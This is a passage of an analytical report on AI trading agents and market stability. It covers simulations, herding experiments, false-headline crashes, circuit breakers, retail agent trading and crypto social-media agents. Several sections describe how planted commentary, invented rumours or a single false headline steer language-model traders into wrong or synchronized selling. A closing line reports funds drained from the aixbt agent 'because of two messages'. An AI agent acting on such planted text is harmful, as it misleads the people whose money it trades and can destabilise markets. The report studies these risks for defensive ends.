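Eight of these models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to just over two. The typical price error depends on the square root of the variance, so if the corrective orders are equally strong in both cases, eight correlated models leave an error about twice as large as eight independent ones.

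### More capable models, more similar trades

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the price gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They asked each model five times per scenario, averaged its answers, and subtracted the part that the price gap explained. They then correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

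Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. The researchers measured capability with a general-knowledge exam and with users' ratings of chatbots, neither of which tests trading. Each measure accounted for roughly half of the variation in similarity between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee diversity among a market's traders.

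The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model can shift all six. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, and random noise lowers any correlation, so part of the trend could come from stronger models being more consistent rather than reasoning more alike. The strongest model on the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is well behind the best models now available.

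Stronger models also don't necessarily raise the floor, which is the correlation multiplied by the variance. If the correlation rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while the variance fell from 0.025 to 0.015, the floor would drop from 0.010 to 0.009. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning may reduce the variance, but they give a single floor for the whole panel. The paper's title therefore states a plausible hypothesis that this experiment only partly tests.

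### Sound information and misleading commentary

In Ross and colleagues' first simulated market, language-model traders trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The fundamental value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and falls to 90 after two thirds. The language models receive the price, its recent history, their own holdings, and a slightly inaccurate signal of the fundamental value. All the language-model traders in a run use the same model, and Ross and colleagues ran each setting five times.

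With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the fundamental value as language models replaced more of the noise traders. When language models made up the whole market, the average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively. Its orders grew by 1.51 shares for each unit of gap between price and value, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet.

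Aggressive correction doesn't always help. The simulated price moves by the average order times a constant that is larger in a thin market, where fewer shares are on offer. If the constant is 0.5, one round shrinks a gap of 20 to about 5 with Gemini's orders and 8.5 with Sonnet's. If it is 1.5, each round multiplies the gap by about −1.27 with Gemini and −0.73 with Sonnet. Both would overshoot, but Gemini's overshoots would grow each round, while Sonnet's would shrink until the price settled.

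The comparison with noise traders is also a weak test, because their orders have no connection to the fundamental value, so any trader that used the signal would do better. Still, the result shows that similar behaviour isn't harmful in itself. When all the traders have a good estimate of the value, acting alike moves the price towards it faster.

The second market adds eight pieces of commentary to every trader's input in every round. In the neutral version, these are generic remarks that point in different directions, and the models still track the fundamental value better than noise traders do. In the misleading version, all eight say the value signal is 25 to 30% too high and tell the traders to use a lower estimate. The average price error then rises with the share of language-model traders, reaching five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders.

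After the jump from 100 to 120, for example, the price is still near 100, so a trader that relies on the signal buys. A trader that marks the signal down by 25 to 30% gets a value between 84 and 90, so it sells. With neutral commentary, every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction. With misleading commentary in a market of only language models, the share of such orders fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, which did worse than chance.

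Ross and colleagues ran each of these settings only three times. The main effect is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the three models is less certain. The commentary is also an unusually strong test. It includes an instruction, so the experiment partly measures whether the models follow directions in their input. No other source contradicts it, and real commentary is rarely so unanimous.

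Neither market mixes different language models. The panel shows that different models trade alike, and the second market shows that a shared error does damage, but no single experiment connects these findings. Ross and colleagues give a theoretical reason why mixing models might not help. Mixing model families can reduce the similarity that comes from training, but not the similarity that comes from reading the same text.

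The researchers wrote the commentary in advance, so the traders could not influence it, and it stayed equally gloomy however far the price fell. The simulation therefore models how commentary affects the price, but not the reverse. In a real market, a falling price could bring more pessimistic commentary, which would increase the error, or articles calling the share a bargain, which would reduce it.

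### Agents that also write the posts

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with both links. Its 100 agents run on GPT-4o and trade ten Chinese industry indexes over five simulated months in 2023. Each agent's persona is based on real investors from the platform Xueqiu and includes habits such as selling winning investments too early.

Every day, an agent reads posts on a simulated forum, votes on them or reposts them, and looks up news. It then updates a written statement of its beliefs, decides whether to trade, and writes its own post. The forum ranks posts by votes and age, as Reddit does, and shows agents posts from others who trade in similar ways. An agent's trades, posts and votes can therefore all affect what others later read.

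GPT-4o also scores the belief statements to produce a market-wide sentiment signal. The signal and the price index rose and then fell together. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a self-reinforcing bubble followed by a collapse. But news can move both beliefs and prices, so the shared pattern alone doesn't establish a loop. The prompts also encourage trend-following by guiding 60% of the agents to trade on technical signals such as price trends. Running the same market without the forum would show how much the posts contribute.

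The rumour experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers changed the information themselves. In the normal version, the system sends each day's most important news to the best-connected agents. In the other version, it sends them invented bad news, such as a claim that the shipping company COSCO is close to bankruptcy. With the invented news, sell orders per buy order rose from 0.495 to 0.997, so sales went from a third of all orders to half. The agents' valuations were 27.5% lower than in the normal version, and prices fell sharply.

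Since only the best-connected agents received the rumours directly, the pessimism probably spread to the others through posts, falling prices or both. The experiment can't separate these routes. It also replaced real news, some of it favourable, such as an interest-rate cut, so part of the difference may come from the missing good news.

With 1,000 agents, the simulated index had a correlation of 0.77 with the real one. This is weak evidence that the agents behave like investors, because they read the real news from those months. GPT-4o's training data also cover most of the period, so the model may already have contained information about how the market moved.

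### Bubbles from prices alone

Language-model agents can also produce bubbles with no commentary or posts to read. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 laboratory experiment with 15 language models in place of people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and their forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, which gives a fundamental value of 3/0.05 = 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, it is about 98, so a forecast that is far too high nearly comes true. When the agents expect the last price to continue, the price drifts back to 60, but when they extrapolate a rise strongly enough, it keeps climbing. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, so they benefit from matching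 the crowd even when the crowd is wrong.

In the original experiment, five of the six groups of people produced a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods. Four of the language models produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B produced one in 40% of runs. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, with an average peak price of about 920, compared with 790 for people. The other ten models produced no bubbles, and for three of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, the price stayed at or very near 60.

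The agents running Gemini 3 Flash all gave the same forecast, which did no harm because the forecast was right. The effect of capability was also less regular than in Ross and colleagues' panel. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles, but they disappeared when the researchers switched off its reasoning. They suggest that a model needs enough capability to extrapolate a trend, but that a still more capable model instead calculates the fundamental value and uses it.

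That stability did not hold when different models traded together. In a market of six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own, about half of 50 runs had a bubble. Some began after 25 calm periods. The two models that normally forecast around 60 had switched to following the trend. The price rose well above 650, which would have been impossible if they had kept forecasting around 60.

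Saxena and colleagues examined this switch by placing one such model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash started by forecasting 60, then began to estimate what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that. This earned it an average of 536 points per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents, but also made bubbles rise and burst faster than in a market of six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini moved more slowly from the fundamental value towards the trend, which earned it only 320 points but made the bubbles build up more gradually.

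It is unclear how far the stable results would carry over to real shares, because no one can calculate a real share's fundamental value by dividing two known numbers. Some of the models had also learned about the 2008 experiment in training. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its prompt. But none of the models could give the height of the original bubbles, and most of the models that formed bubbles showed no sign of having learned about the experiment.

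In a different design, language models traded in a classic laboratory auction. They also behaved in human-like ways, and their combined behaviour produced familiar market patterns. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that the models picked up these tendencies from human writing about markets, and that regulators could require prompts to include instructions that counteract them.

### Experiments in which models herded less than people

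Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). They used language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders buy and sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the price and all earlier trades, and receives a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the colour, the trader states what it would do if the signal were white and what it would do if it were blue. A trader herds if it follows the majority of earlier trades whatever its signal.

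In one version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders should always follow their own signals. The language models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other version, the price adjusts too slowly and herding can be profitable, yet the models followed their signals 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The models never herded in either version. The professionals herded in only 5 or 6% of decisions, so most of their departures from their signals took other forms, such as not trading.

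The models' explanations show that they avoided herding partly by making a mistake. In one case, four of the six earlier decisions were to buy, one was to sell, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that it should sell because a bad signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, for an expected value of 30. This ignored the information in the earlier trades, which raised the expected value to 83 even with a bad signal, so the model should have bought.

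The same habit could explain why these traders look independent while those of Ross and colleagues fail together. In both experiments, the models relied heavily on a direct statement about the asset's value. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate statement, while Ross and colleagues gave all of them the same one. If 101 traders each follow their own signal that is right 70% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but if they all follow one shared signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time. Both groups would be rational under Hansen and Lee's definition, because no trader copies another.

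Hansen and Lee say they don't test what happens when many firms use the same model. Their experiment is about imitation, which is only one way traders can end up on the same side of the market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also concludes that the early evidence on herding is mixed. The agents in *Machine Spirits* had no private signals and earned more by predicting the crowd.

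Models may also herd more once firms adapt them for trading. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version with slow prices, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. In simulations of longer markets, prices usually reached the correct value faster with these models. But occasionally a run of wrong signals led all the models to trade in the wrong direction and the price stayed wrong, so the average error never disappeared.

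Another test changed only the colours of the signals. With green for good news and red for bad, the models behaved much as before. With the colours reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good news every time, although its instructions defined the colours correctly. An association from training had overridden the prompt. If many traders used a model with this flaw, they would all make the same error even if they received separate signals. The newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected, but all four models in the study are now old.

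### When hundreds of agents sell at once

None of these experiments limits how fast a crowd of agents can do damage. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, studied that speed in a simulated market. They recorded how three recent language models trade a single position, then filled the market with hundreds of agents that make the same decisions.

One test reproduced a crash the size of the one in May 2010, in which the price fell by 9.2%. With 400 added agents whose model sells when prices fall, the same shock produced a fall of 17.3%. The agents deepened the crash without false news or contact with one another, because each one's sales lowered the price that the others reacted to.

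In the simple loop from the beginning, feedback multiplies the effect of a lasting shock by 1/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the gain. The crash became 1.88 times as deep, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.47. By this estimate the loop is still stable, but twice as many agents would bring the gain close to 1. The estimate is crude because real selling isn't proportional to the price fall, and an agent that has sold its whole position can't sell any more.

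In the other test, the agents read one false headline. All three language models had responded to it by selling everything they held, and with 400 agents the market crashed in every run. Each agent sold in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a false headline.

Two controls outside the language model removed both effects: an automatic halt that freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the model to respond, and a hard limit on losses. They worked in all 15 variations of the market that Wang and Saxena tried. Real agents would hold different positions and act at different times, which should spread out the selling. The simulation is therefore better evidence for how the controls work than for how many agents it takes to cause a crash. The design of a loss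 limit matters, because in August 2007 the funds that sold to limit their losses pushed prices down further.

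## False posts that moved real share prices, and the safeguards against them

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Between 1:08 and 1:10, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell by about 1%. The S&P 500 fell by a similar proportion, briefly reducing the value of its companies by about $136 billion. AP staff wrote from other accounts that the post was false, and the White House press secretary told reporters that the president was fine. By about 1:13, prices were back near their earlier level.

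The hackers' story needed no confirmation because traders already trusted AP. But it was easy to disprove, because reporters inside the White House had heard no explosions and AP could confirm that it had not written the post.

### The tariff pause of 7 April 2025

The later report moved prices about six times as far and took longer to correct. US shares had been falling since President Trump announced tariffs on 2 April. On the morning of 7 April, Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) traces how his answer became a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

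| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | Hassett gives the noncommittal answer |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to rise |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with nearly 700 followers, posts the false headline |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers, posts it |
| 10:14 | The business channel CNBC mentions it while trying to explain the rally |
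| 10:18 | The S&P 500 is up nearly 6% in ten minutes |
| 10:20 | Reuters carries the headline, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports a denial by the White House press secretary |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |

The Journal, an Irish news site, puts the gain at $2.4 trillion. Most of it was gone by about 10:40. Over the day, the S&P 500 ranged from 4.7% below the previous close to 3.4% above it, and closed 0.2% lower.

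Prices began to rise two minutes before the first known post, so the posts on X probably amplified the rally rather than started it. Nobody has established where the headline came from. The owner of Hammer Capital later wrote that trading desks had been sending it out since 10:09. But when NBC News asked, the owner claimed to have seen it on CNBC and Reuters, and pointed to the Reuters headline, which was published nine minutes after the post. A screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note with the headline also circulated, but the bank found no evidence that it was genuine.

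The price rise made the headline more believable. The people behind Walter Bloomberg told The Wall Street Journal that they had found the headline on another account and judged it credible "given the market movement". GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) describes how their post then prompted discussion on CNBC, which had been looking for a reason for the rally. Reuters cited CNBC. Anyone who checked the headline at 10:20 would have found it on a large account, a television channel and a news agency, and seen the market rising sharply, but none of this was independent confirmation.

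Traders can become far too confident in a headline if they treat reactions to it as independent evidence. In an invented example, a trader first gives the headline a 20% chance of being true, and believes that a price jump, a mention on CNBC and a Reuters story are each four times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Treating them as independent evidence raises the chance to 50%, then 80%, then 94%. But if the price rose because of the headline, CNBC was explaining the price, and Reuters was copying CNBC, all three would have happened whether or not the headline was true, so the chance is still 20%.

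The size of the rally suggests that traders thought the headline was probably true but were not certain. When Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later, the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. If a pause was worth about as much on 7 April, a 6% rise implies that traders gave the headline a little over a 60% chance of being true. This estimate is crude because the actual announcement also raised tariffs on China.

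### What is known about automated traders

Commentators blamed trading programs for both swings, mostly because prices moved so fast. NBC News wrote that investors "instantly digested" the 2025 headline and that many of them use software to search text for signals to buy or sell. Many firms do use such software, but NBC News gave no data on who traded in those minutes.

A rapid fall in the share price is weak evidence that software read the false post. A person can read a one-line headline and place an order within seconds, so a fall that takes two minutes doesn't require software that reads. Programs can also make the fall worse without reading anything. Some sell because the price is falling, and market makers' programs withdraw their offers to buy when prices move unusually fast, so each sale lowers the price more. To separate these explanations, researchers would need order records that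 identify the programs and each one's inputs.

The human part of the 2025 loop is much better documented. People decided to post the headline, read it out on air and publish it. Posts citing or explaining the first price move appeared two to four minutes after it, about as fast as people can type.

No model had to be retrained for this to happen. A program with fixed rules for headlines and prices would have responded to the new price as soon as it arrived, as the people at Walter Bloomberg did. This immediate response also made the reversal fast, because a program that buys on news of a tariff pause will sell on news that there is none. The denial also undermined all the apparent confirmations at once, because they all depended on one claim.

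In the simple loop from the beginning, with a gain of 0.5 and outside news worth 0.2, the signal settles at 0.4. A false report that adds 0.3 in each round moves it to 1. Once a denial removes the report, the signal falls to 0.7, then 0.55, and continues towards 0.4. With a gain of 1.2, the signal would stay at 1 even after the denial, because the feedback alone would hold it there. The quick recoveries in 2013 and 2025 therefore suggest that the gain was below 1, or that traders treated the denial as strong news in the opposite direction.

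### When no trusted denial is available

The denial took a few minutes in 2013 but 24 minutes from the first price move in 2025, probably because the claim was about what the president was considering, and only a few officials could say that it was false. A claim that a large shareholder secretly plans to sell is even harder to deny, because the company may not know whether it is true and the shareholder may prefer to say nothing.

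A denial also fails if people don't trust whoever makes it. A bank in trouble has the same reason as a healthy one to call itself sound, and a rumour can come true if enough depositors leave because of it. The White House called the pause "fake news" on 7 April, then announced one on 9 April. The denial may have been accurate at the time, but traders now have a reason to give the next one less weight. A hacker can also take over the account that people would check for a denial, as happened in the AP case.

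Without a denial, the price returns to its earlier level only if enough traders doubt the report and bet against it, which is risky because they can lose money for as long as others believe it. If too few do, the error may last until the company publishes results. A rumour that lasts this long can also affect later models through their training data. The tariff report would have little effect on a model trained on daily price changes, because the index ended the day almost unchanged. But if a rumour holds a share price up for a month, the model learns to treat similar rumours as good news.

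### Price moves that pauses and halts miss

After the flash crash of May 2010, US exchanges and regulators developed a system called limit up–limit down, which they began to introduce two weeks before the AP hoax. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% on either side for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. If the lowest offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, or the highest bid stays at the top, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

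Because the band follows the price, the system catches sudden jumps better than steady moves. Suppose a share rises steadily by 6% in ten minutes, the same amount the S&P 500 rose on 7 April. The five-minute average lags the price by two and a half minutes, so the share is only about 1.5% above it. The exchanges update the average in steps of 1%, which can widen the gap, but not to the 5% limit. A share that drops 3% every five minutes can lose 17% in half an hour without triggering a pause.

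The market-wide halt instead depends on how far the S&P 500 falls below the previous day's close. If it falls 7%, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% limit applies. Rises don't trigger a halt, so the 9.5% gain on 9 April did not stop trading. If a false post lifts the index above the previous close and it then drops, only the part of the drop below that close counts. At its highest point on 7 April, the index would have had to drop about 10% to reach the 7% limit.

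So neither safeguard was designed for moves like these two, though trading in a few volatile shares may have paused. A pause helps only if somebody establishes the truth before it ends. A five-minute pause would have been long enough in 2013. In 2025, a five-minute pause from 10:09 would have ended as CNBC first mentioned the headline, and a 15-minute halt from 10:14 would have ended before the denial.

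A drawback of tighter limits is that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 with limits of 5% and 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system. Wang and Saxena halted only the agents' own orders in their simulation, which avoids closing the market to everyone else.

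The US safeguards also apply only during the regular trading day, and some brokers offer trading outside it. The trading app Robinhood already lets customers trade hundreds of stocks from Sunday evening to Friday evening. At night there are fewer buyers and sellers, so each order moves the price further. Robinhood (2026) said in September that it planned to add weekend trading, so that customers need not wait until Monday to act on Saturday's headlines. That wait acts as a long trading pause, giving companies and reporters time to correct a false report before anyone trades on it.

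### Retail accounts that AI agents trade

In 2025 a retail investor who believed the tariff headline generally had to place the order themselves. AI agents can now place it for them. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the US broker Public introduced agentic trading on 31 March 2026, Robinhood on 27 May and SoFi in late June. Robinhood's customers at first had to connect an outside agent, but at the end of September the company announced agents inside its app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes these as available to all of its roughly 29 million customers.

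By then, more than 150,000 of those customers, or about one in 200, had opened accounts for agents, though agents may not trade in all of them. Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood describes these as uses of its tools. That is about 200 uses per account per day, and most are probably requests for prices and other data, not trades.

In late October, Robinhood's chief executive said that customers held more than $250 million in these accounts, according to the Chinese transcript in 智通财经's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is a small sum, roughly $1,700 per account and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. The total for all retail investors is higher, since these figures exclude other brokers.

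A common rule of thumb estimates price impact as the share's daily volatility times the square root of the order's size relative to daily trading volume. Suppose agents put 5% of the $250 million into one share on the same day. If $10 billion of the share normally trades each day and its volatility is 2%, the price moves by about 0.07%. If only $10 million trades each day and the volatility is 5%, the price moves by about 5.6%. Agents still trade far too little to move the whole market, but they could already move a small company's share price, possibly without leaving the 10% band.

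Shared models and data feeds also make the agents more likely to make similar trades. Many of Robinhood's agents may run on the same model, because one of OpenAI's smaller models is free to use in them until the end of 2026. Customers can also pay $8 a month to give their agent ChatterFlow, a feed that tracks what people on social media say about thousands of US shares. If many agents buy a share because of this feed and people post about the price rise, the feed will pick up those posts. No one has yet published evidence that such a loop has moved a price.

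Robinhood limits each agent to the money in a separate account, and by default the customer must approve every trade. Customers can turn approval off, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that they bear the losses either way. Approval slows an agent down, which could give a denial time to arrive, but it is less useful for checking facts. On 7 April 2025, experienced journalists saw the same headline and rising market that a customer would have seen, and still passed on the false report.

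### Do existing rules suffice?

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, spoke about AI agents at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June 2026. In the speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent lead to herding.

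Breeden also raised the possibility of "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be hard to design because regulators would have to know which orders came from agents, and stopping the agents would remove buyers along with sellers.

Breeden said in the speech that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents, that a human can't realistically approve everything agents do, and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient, though Breeden's wording is more tentative. In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters'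 *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

A week before the speech, seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent 13 questions to Paul Atkins, chairman of the SEC (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk that agents trained on similar data will herd or contribute to manipulation. They also asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or social media rumours, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported no public reply as of 13 August, but noted that agencies often answer such letters late or privately.

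There is a good case for leaving the rules as they are. According to elmerdata.ai, Atkins said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. Fraud law already covers people who knowingly or recklessly spread false reports about shares. Since 2010 the SEC has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders against preset limits before sending them. Trading pauses and halts apply to both people and programs. The false reports of 2013 and 2025 did little lasting damage to share prices, the agents' accounts are tiny, and experiments on herding have produced conflicting results. Rules written now for the agents of 2026 might also not fit later ones.

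But it is unclear how Atkins's principle applies when a broker provides the account, another company supplies the model, and the customer connects them. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens following an agent's suggestion to following one from a friend or the internet. If regulators accept this view, customers will be responsible for models they can't inspect.

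Making each firm responsible for its own tools also doesn't address the combined effect of many tools. Even if each broker keeps its customers' agents within sensible limits, agents at several brokers can still sell the same share after the same false post. The four forecasting firms in the earlier example had the same problem. Only someone who can see the orders at all the brokers could measure the combined effect.

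## Crypto agents that read and write social media

Robinhood's agents can use a feed of people's posts but don't post themselves. Since 2024, some AI agents in the cryptocurrency market have both read and written posts. Three of the best known, Truth Terminal, Luna and aixbt, responded to posts on X and published their own, and each had an associated coin.

We expect sentiment loops to be strong in this market because a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, is worth only what the next buyer will pay. It has no profits to compare with its price, whereas a share that rises too far eventually looks expensive next to the company's profits.

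### Truth Terminal and the GOAT coin

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, set up two copies of the language model Claude 3 Opus to talk to each other. Many of their conversations were about Goatse, an obscene internet picture from the 1990s. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey then created Truth Terminal by fine-tuning an open Llama model on conversations with a modified Claude, and gave it limited freedom to post on X.

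On 10 October, somebody created a coin called GOAT on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a coin, and Truth Terminal endorsed it, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the coin's market value (its price times the number of coins) passed $500 million in just over a week.

Pump.fun's design makes early price rises steeper. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) explains that the site sells new coins along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price by a larger amount with each purchase. Each trade also moves the coin's name to the front page. A purchase therefore makes a coin more expensive and more visible, even if nobody's opinion of it has changed.

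It is unclear how much the endorsement added, because Truth Terminal also had a famous supporter. According to the journalist Burt Helm, it had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Andreessen's posts drew attention to the account before anyone created the coin.

Humans also controlled the important steps. Ayrey has said that Truth Terminal writes all its own posts, but Blockworks reports that he approved them before they appeared, which let him steer the account. He also controlled its wallet, and Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, reports that he later sold its holdings of another coin.

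The clearest case of a post moving the price involved a typo. On 20 October, Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Many followers concluded that a human must be writing the posts, and GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to 21 cents, before recovering to 39 cents. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes Ayrey's explanation that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter in a session, because it starts to imitate what it has read. If he is right, other people's careless spelling affected the model's output and, through it, the price. A sentiment score would have missed this because the post was no more negative than usual.

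Truth Terminal's posts also changed its later input. When it mentioned a possible official token, users began "farming" interactions with it, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*. Hundreds of people had already spent months pitching their own coins to it. A model that treated those messages as public opinion would have mistaken the senders' promotion of their own coins for widespread enthusiasm.

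### Luna and the two correlations

Luna is a virtual pop idol on Virtuals Protocol, a platform that issues a coin with each agent. It replies to people who tag it on X and, according to the Ethereum website's page *AI agents*, controls its own wallet. Pantera Research Lab (2024) counted over 100 posts a day from Luna, a quarter of them replies, and 44 from Truth Terminal. It compared the sentiment scores of each agent's posts with the price of its coin. The correlation was 0.275 for Truth Terminal and −0.297 for Luna, whose posts tended to be more positive when its coin was falling.

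Pantera suggests that Luna's cheerfulness was a deliberate strategy to keep holders confident. If such a strategy worked, the posts would have damped price falls, but the correlation can't show whether it did. The table compares two possibilities, assuming that Luna's tone and the price are also subject to unrelated outside influences of equal size.

| | Posts have no effect | Posts support the price |
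|---|---|---|
| Change in tone when the price rises by one unit | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Change in price when the tone rises by one unit | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gain of the loop | 0 | −0.32 |
| Correlation between tone and price | −0.29 | −0.29 |

There is no loop in the first case, and in the second the posts offset part of every price fall. Both produce almost exactly the correlation Pantera measured. If the tone responded to the price by −0.5 and the price responded to the tone by 0.5, the correlation would be zero even though each strongly affected the other.

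Timing gives a little evidence about whether the posts moved the price or followed it. Luna's correlation strengthened to −0.36 with a one-day lag, and Pantera concludes that the posts reacted to the price. Pantera also thinks that Truth Terminal mostly followed its coin's price, although it presents the agents as shaping market sentiment.

A third factor could also have produced these results: the share of replies among Luna's posts, which rose from 5% to 25%. If replies are friendlier than other posts, and the coin's price fell over the same period, the correlation between tone and price would be negative even if neither affected the other.

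The correlations could even be due to chance. GOAT was less than eight weeks old when Pantera published, which allows at most 54 daily observations. Prices also change slowly, so neighbouring days provide much of the same information. If the correlation from one day to the next were 0.9 for the price and 0.5 for the tone, the 54 days would provide only about as much evidence as 20 independent ones, and a correlation as large as 0.275 would arise by chance about one time in four. Pantera reports no sample size or significance test. It also invests in crypto, so it benefits when people think AI agents matter to the market.

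### aixbt, from posts to posts

The agent aixbt comes closest to a complete sentiment loop because it both reads and publishes opinions about crypto. A developer known only as Rxbt launched it on Virtuals in November 2024. It follows more than 400 influential accounts on X, according to Datawallet's *What is aiXBT?*, and comments on which coins are gaining attention. It doesn't place trades for its followers, as Plisio's *AIXBT Explained* points out, so any effect on prices depends on what people do after reading its posts.

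Suppose an influential account praises a small coin. aixbt reports that the coin is attracting interest, some followers buy it, and the price rises. The influential accounts then write about the rise, and aixbt reads their posts. Dynamic's *Powering the Portal for aixbt’s Deepest Insights* gives an average of 34,000 views per aixbt post in the first month, when the account had about 105,000 followers. But view counts don't show how many people bought, or whether they would have bought anyway after reading the original praise.

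Other bots were also filling the feeds that aixbt and its sources read. CoinDesk's *AI Agents Capture Attention as AiXBT, ai16z, and Virtuals Surge* reported in December 2024 that AI bots wrote the first replies to nearly all of CoinDesk's posts. aixbt follows a fixed list of accounts, which keeps most such replies out of its direct input, but the people on the list still see them.

A second possible loop runs through aixbt's own coin, AIXBT. Owning enough of it gives access to a research tool, so a better reputation gives people a reason to buy the coin, and a rising coin gives them a reason to talk about the agent. The coin's value did grow almost in step with the audience:

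| | Followers | Value of all AIXBT coins | Value per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one month | 105,000 | $200 million | $1,900 |
| 30 December 2024 | 240,000 | $500 million | $2,100 |
| Datawallet's later count | 400,000 | $700 million | $1,750 |

We would expect this if fame raised the price, but also if the price attracted followers, or if a general boom in AI coins did both. Later events suggest that the boom mattered a great deal. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) report in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that AI-agent coins peaked in January 2025 and had lost 88–99% of their value by the middle of the year. A loss in that range would have reduced AIXBT from $700 million to between $7 million and $84 million. Yet aixbt kept its audience, which Plisio puts at roughly 450,000, so a large following was evidently not enough to hold up the price.

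The number of accounts mentioning aixbt later fell as well, from a one-year high on 1 November 2025 to a one-year low on 9 February 2026, according to LunarCrush, which tracks social media. The high came long after agent coins crashed, so mentions were a poor guide to the coins' value.

It is also unclear how much of aixbt's output came from the model alone. In a test described by ChainCatcher, its replies looked machine-written, partly because it gave a football answer that was a year out of date. The test couldn't show who wrote the hourly market posts, which matter more for the feedback loop. Like Luna, aixbt has its own wallet, but other people may still be able to move the money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) cites a March 2025 news report that $100,000 in ether had vanished from aixbt "because of two messages".

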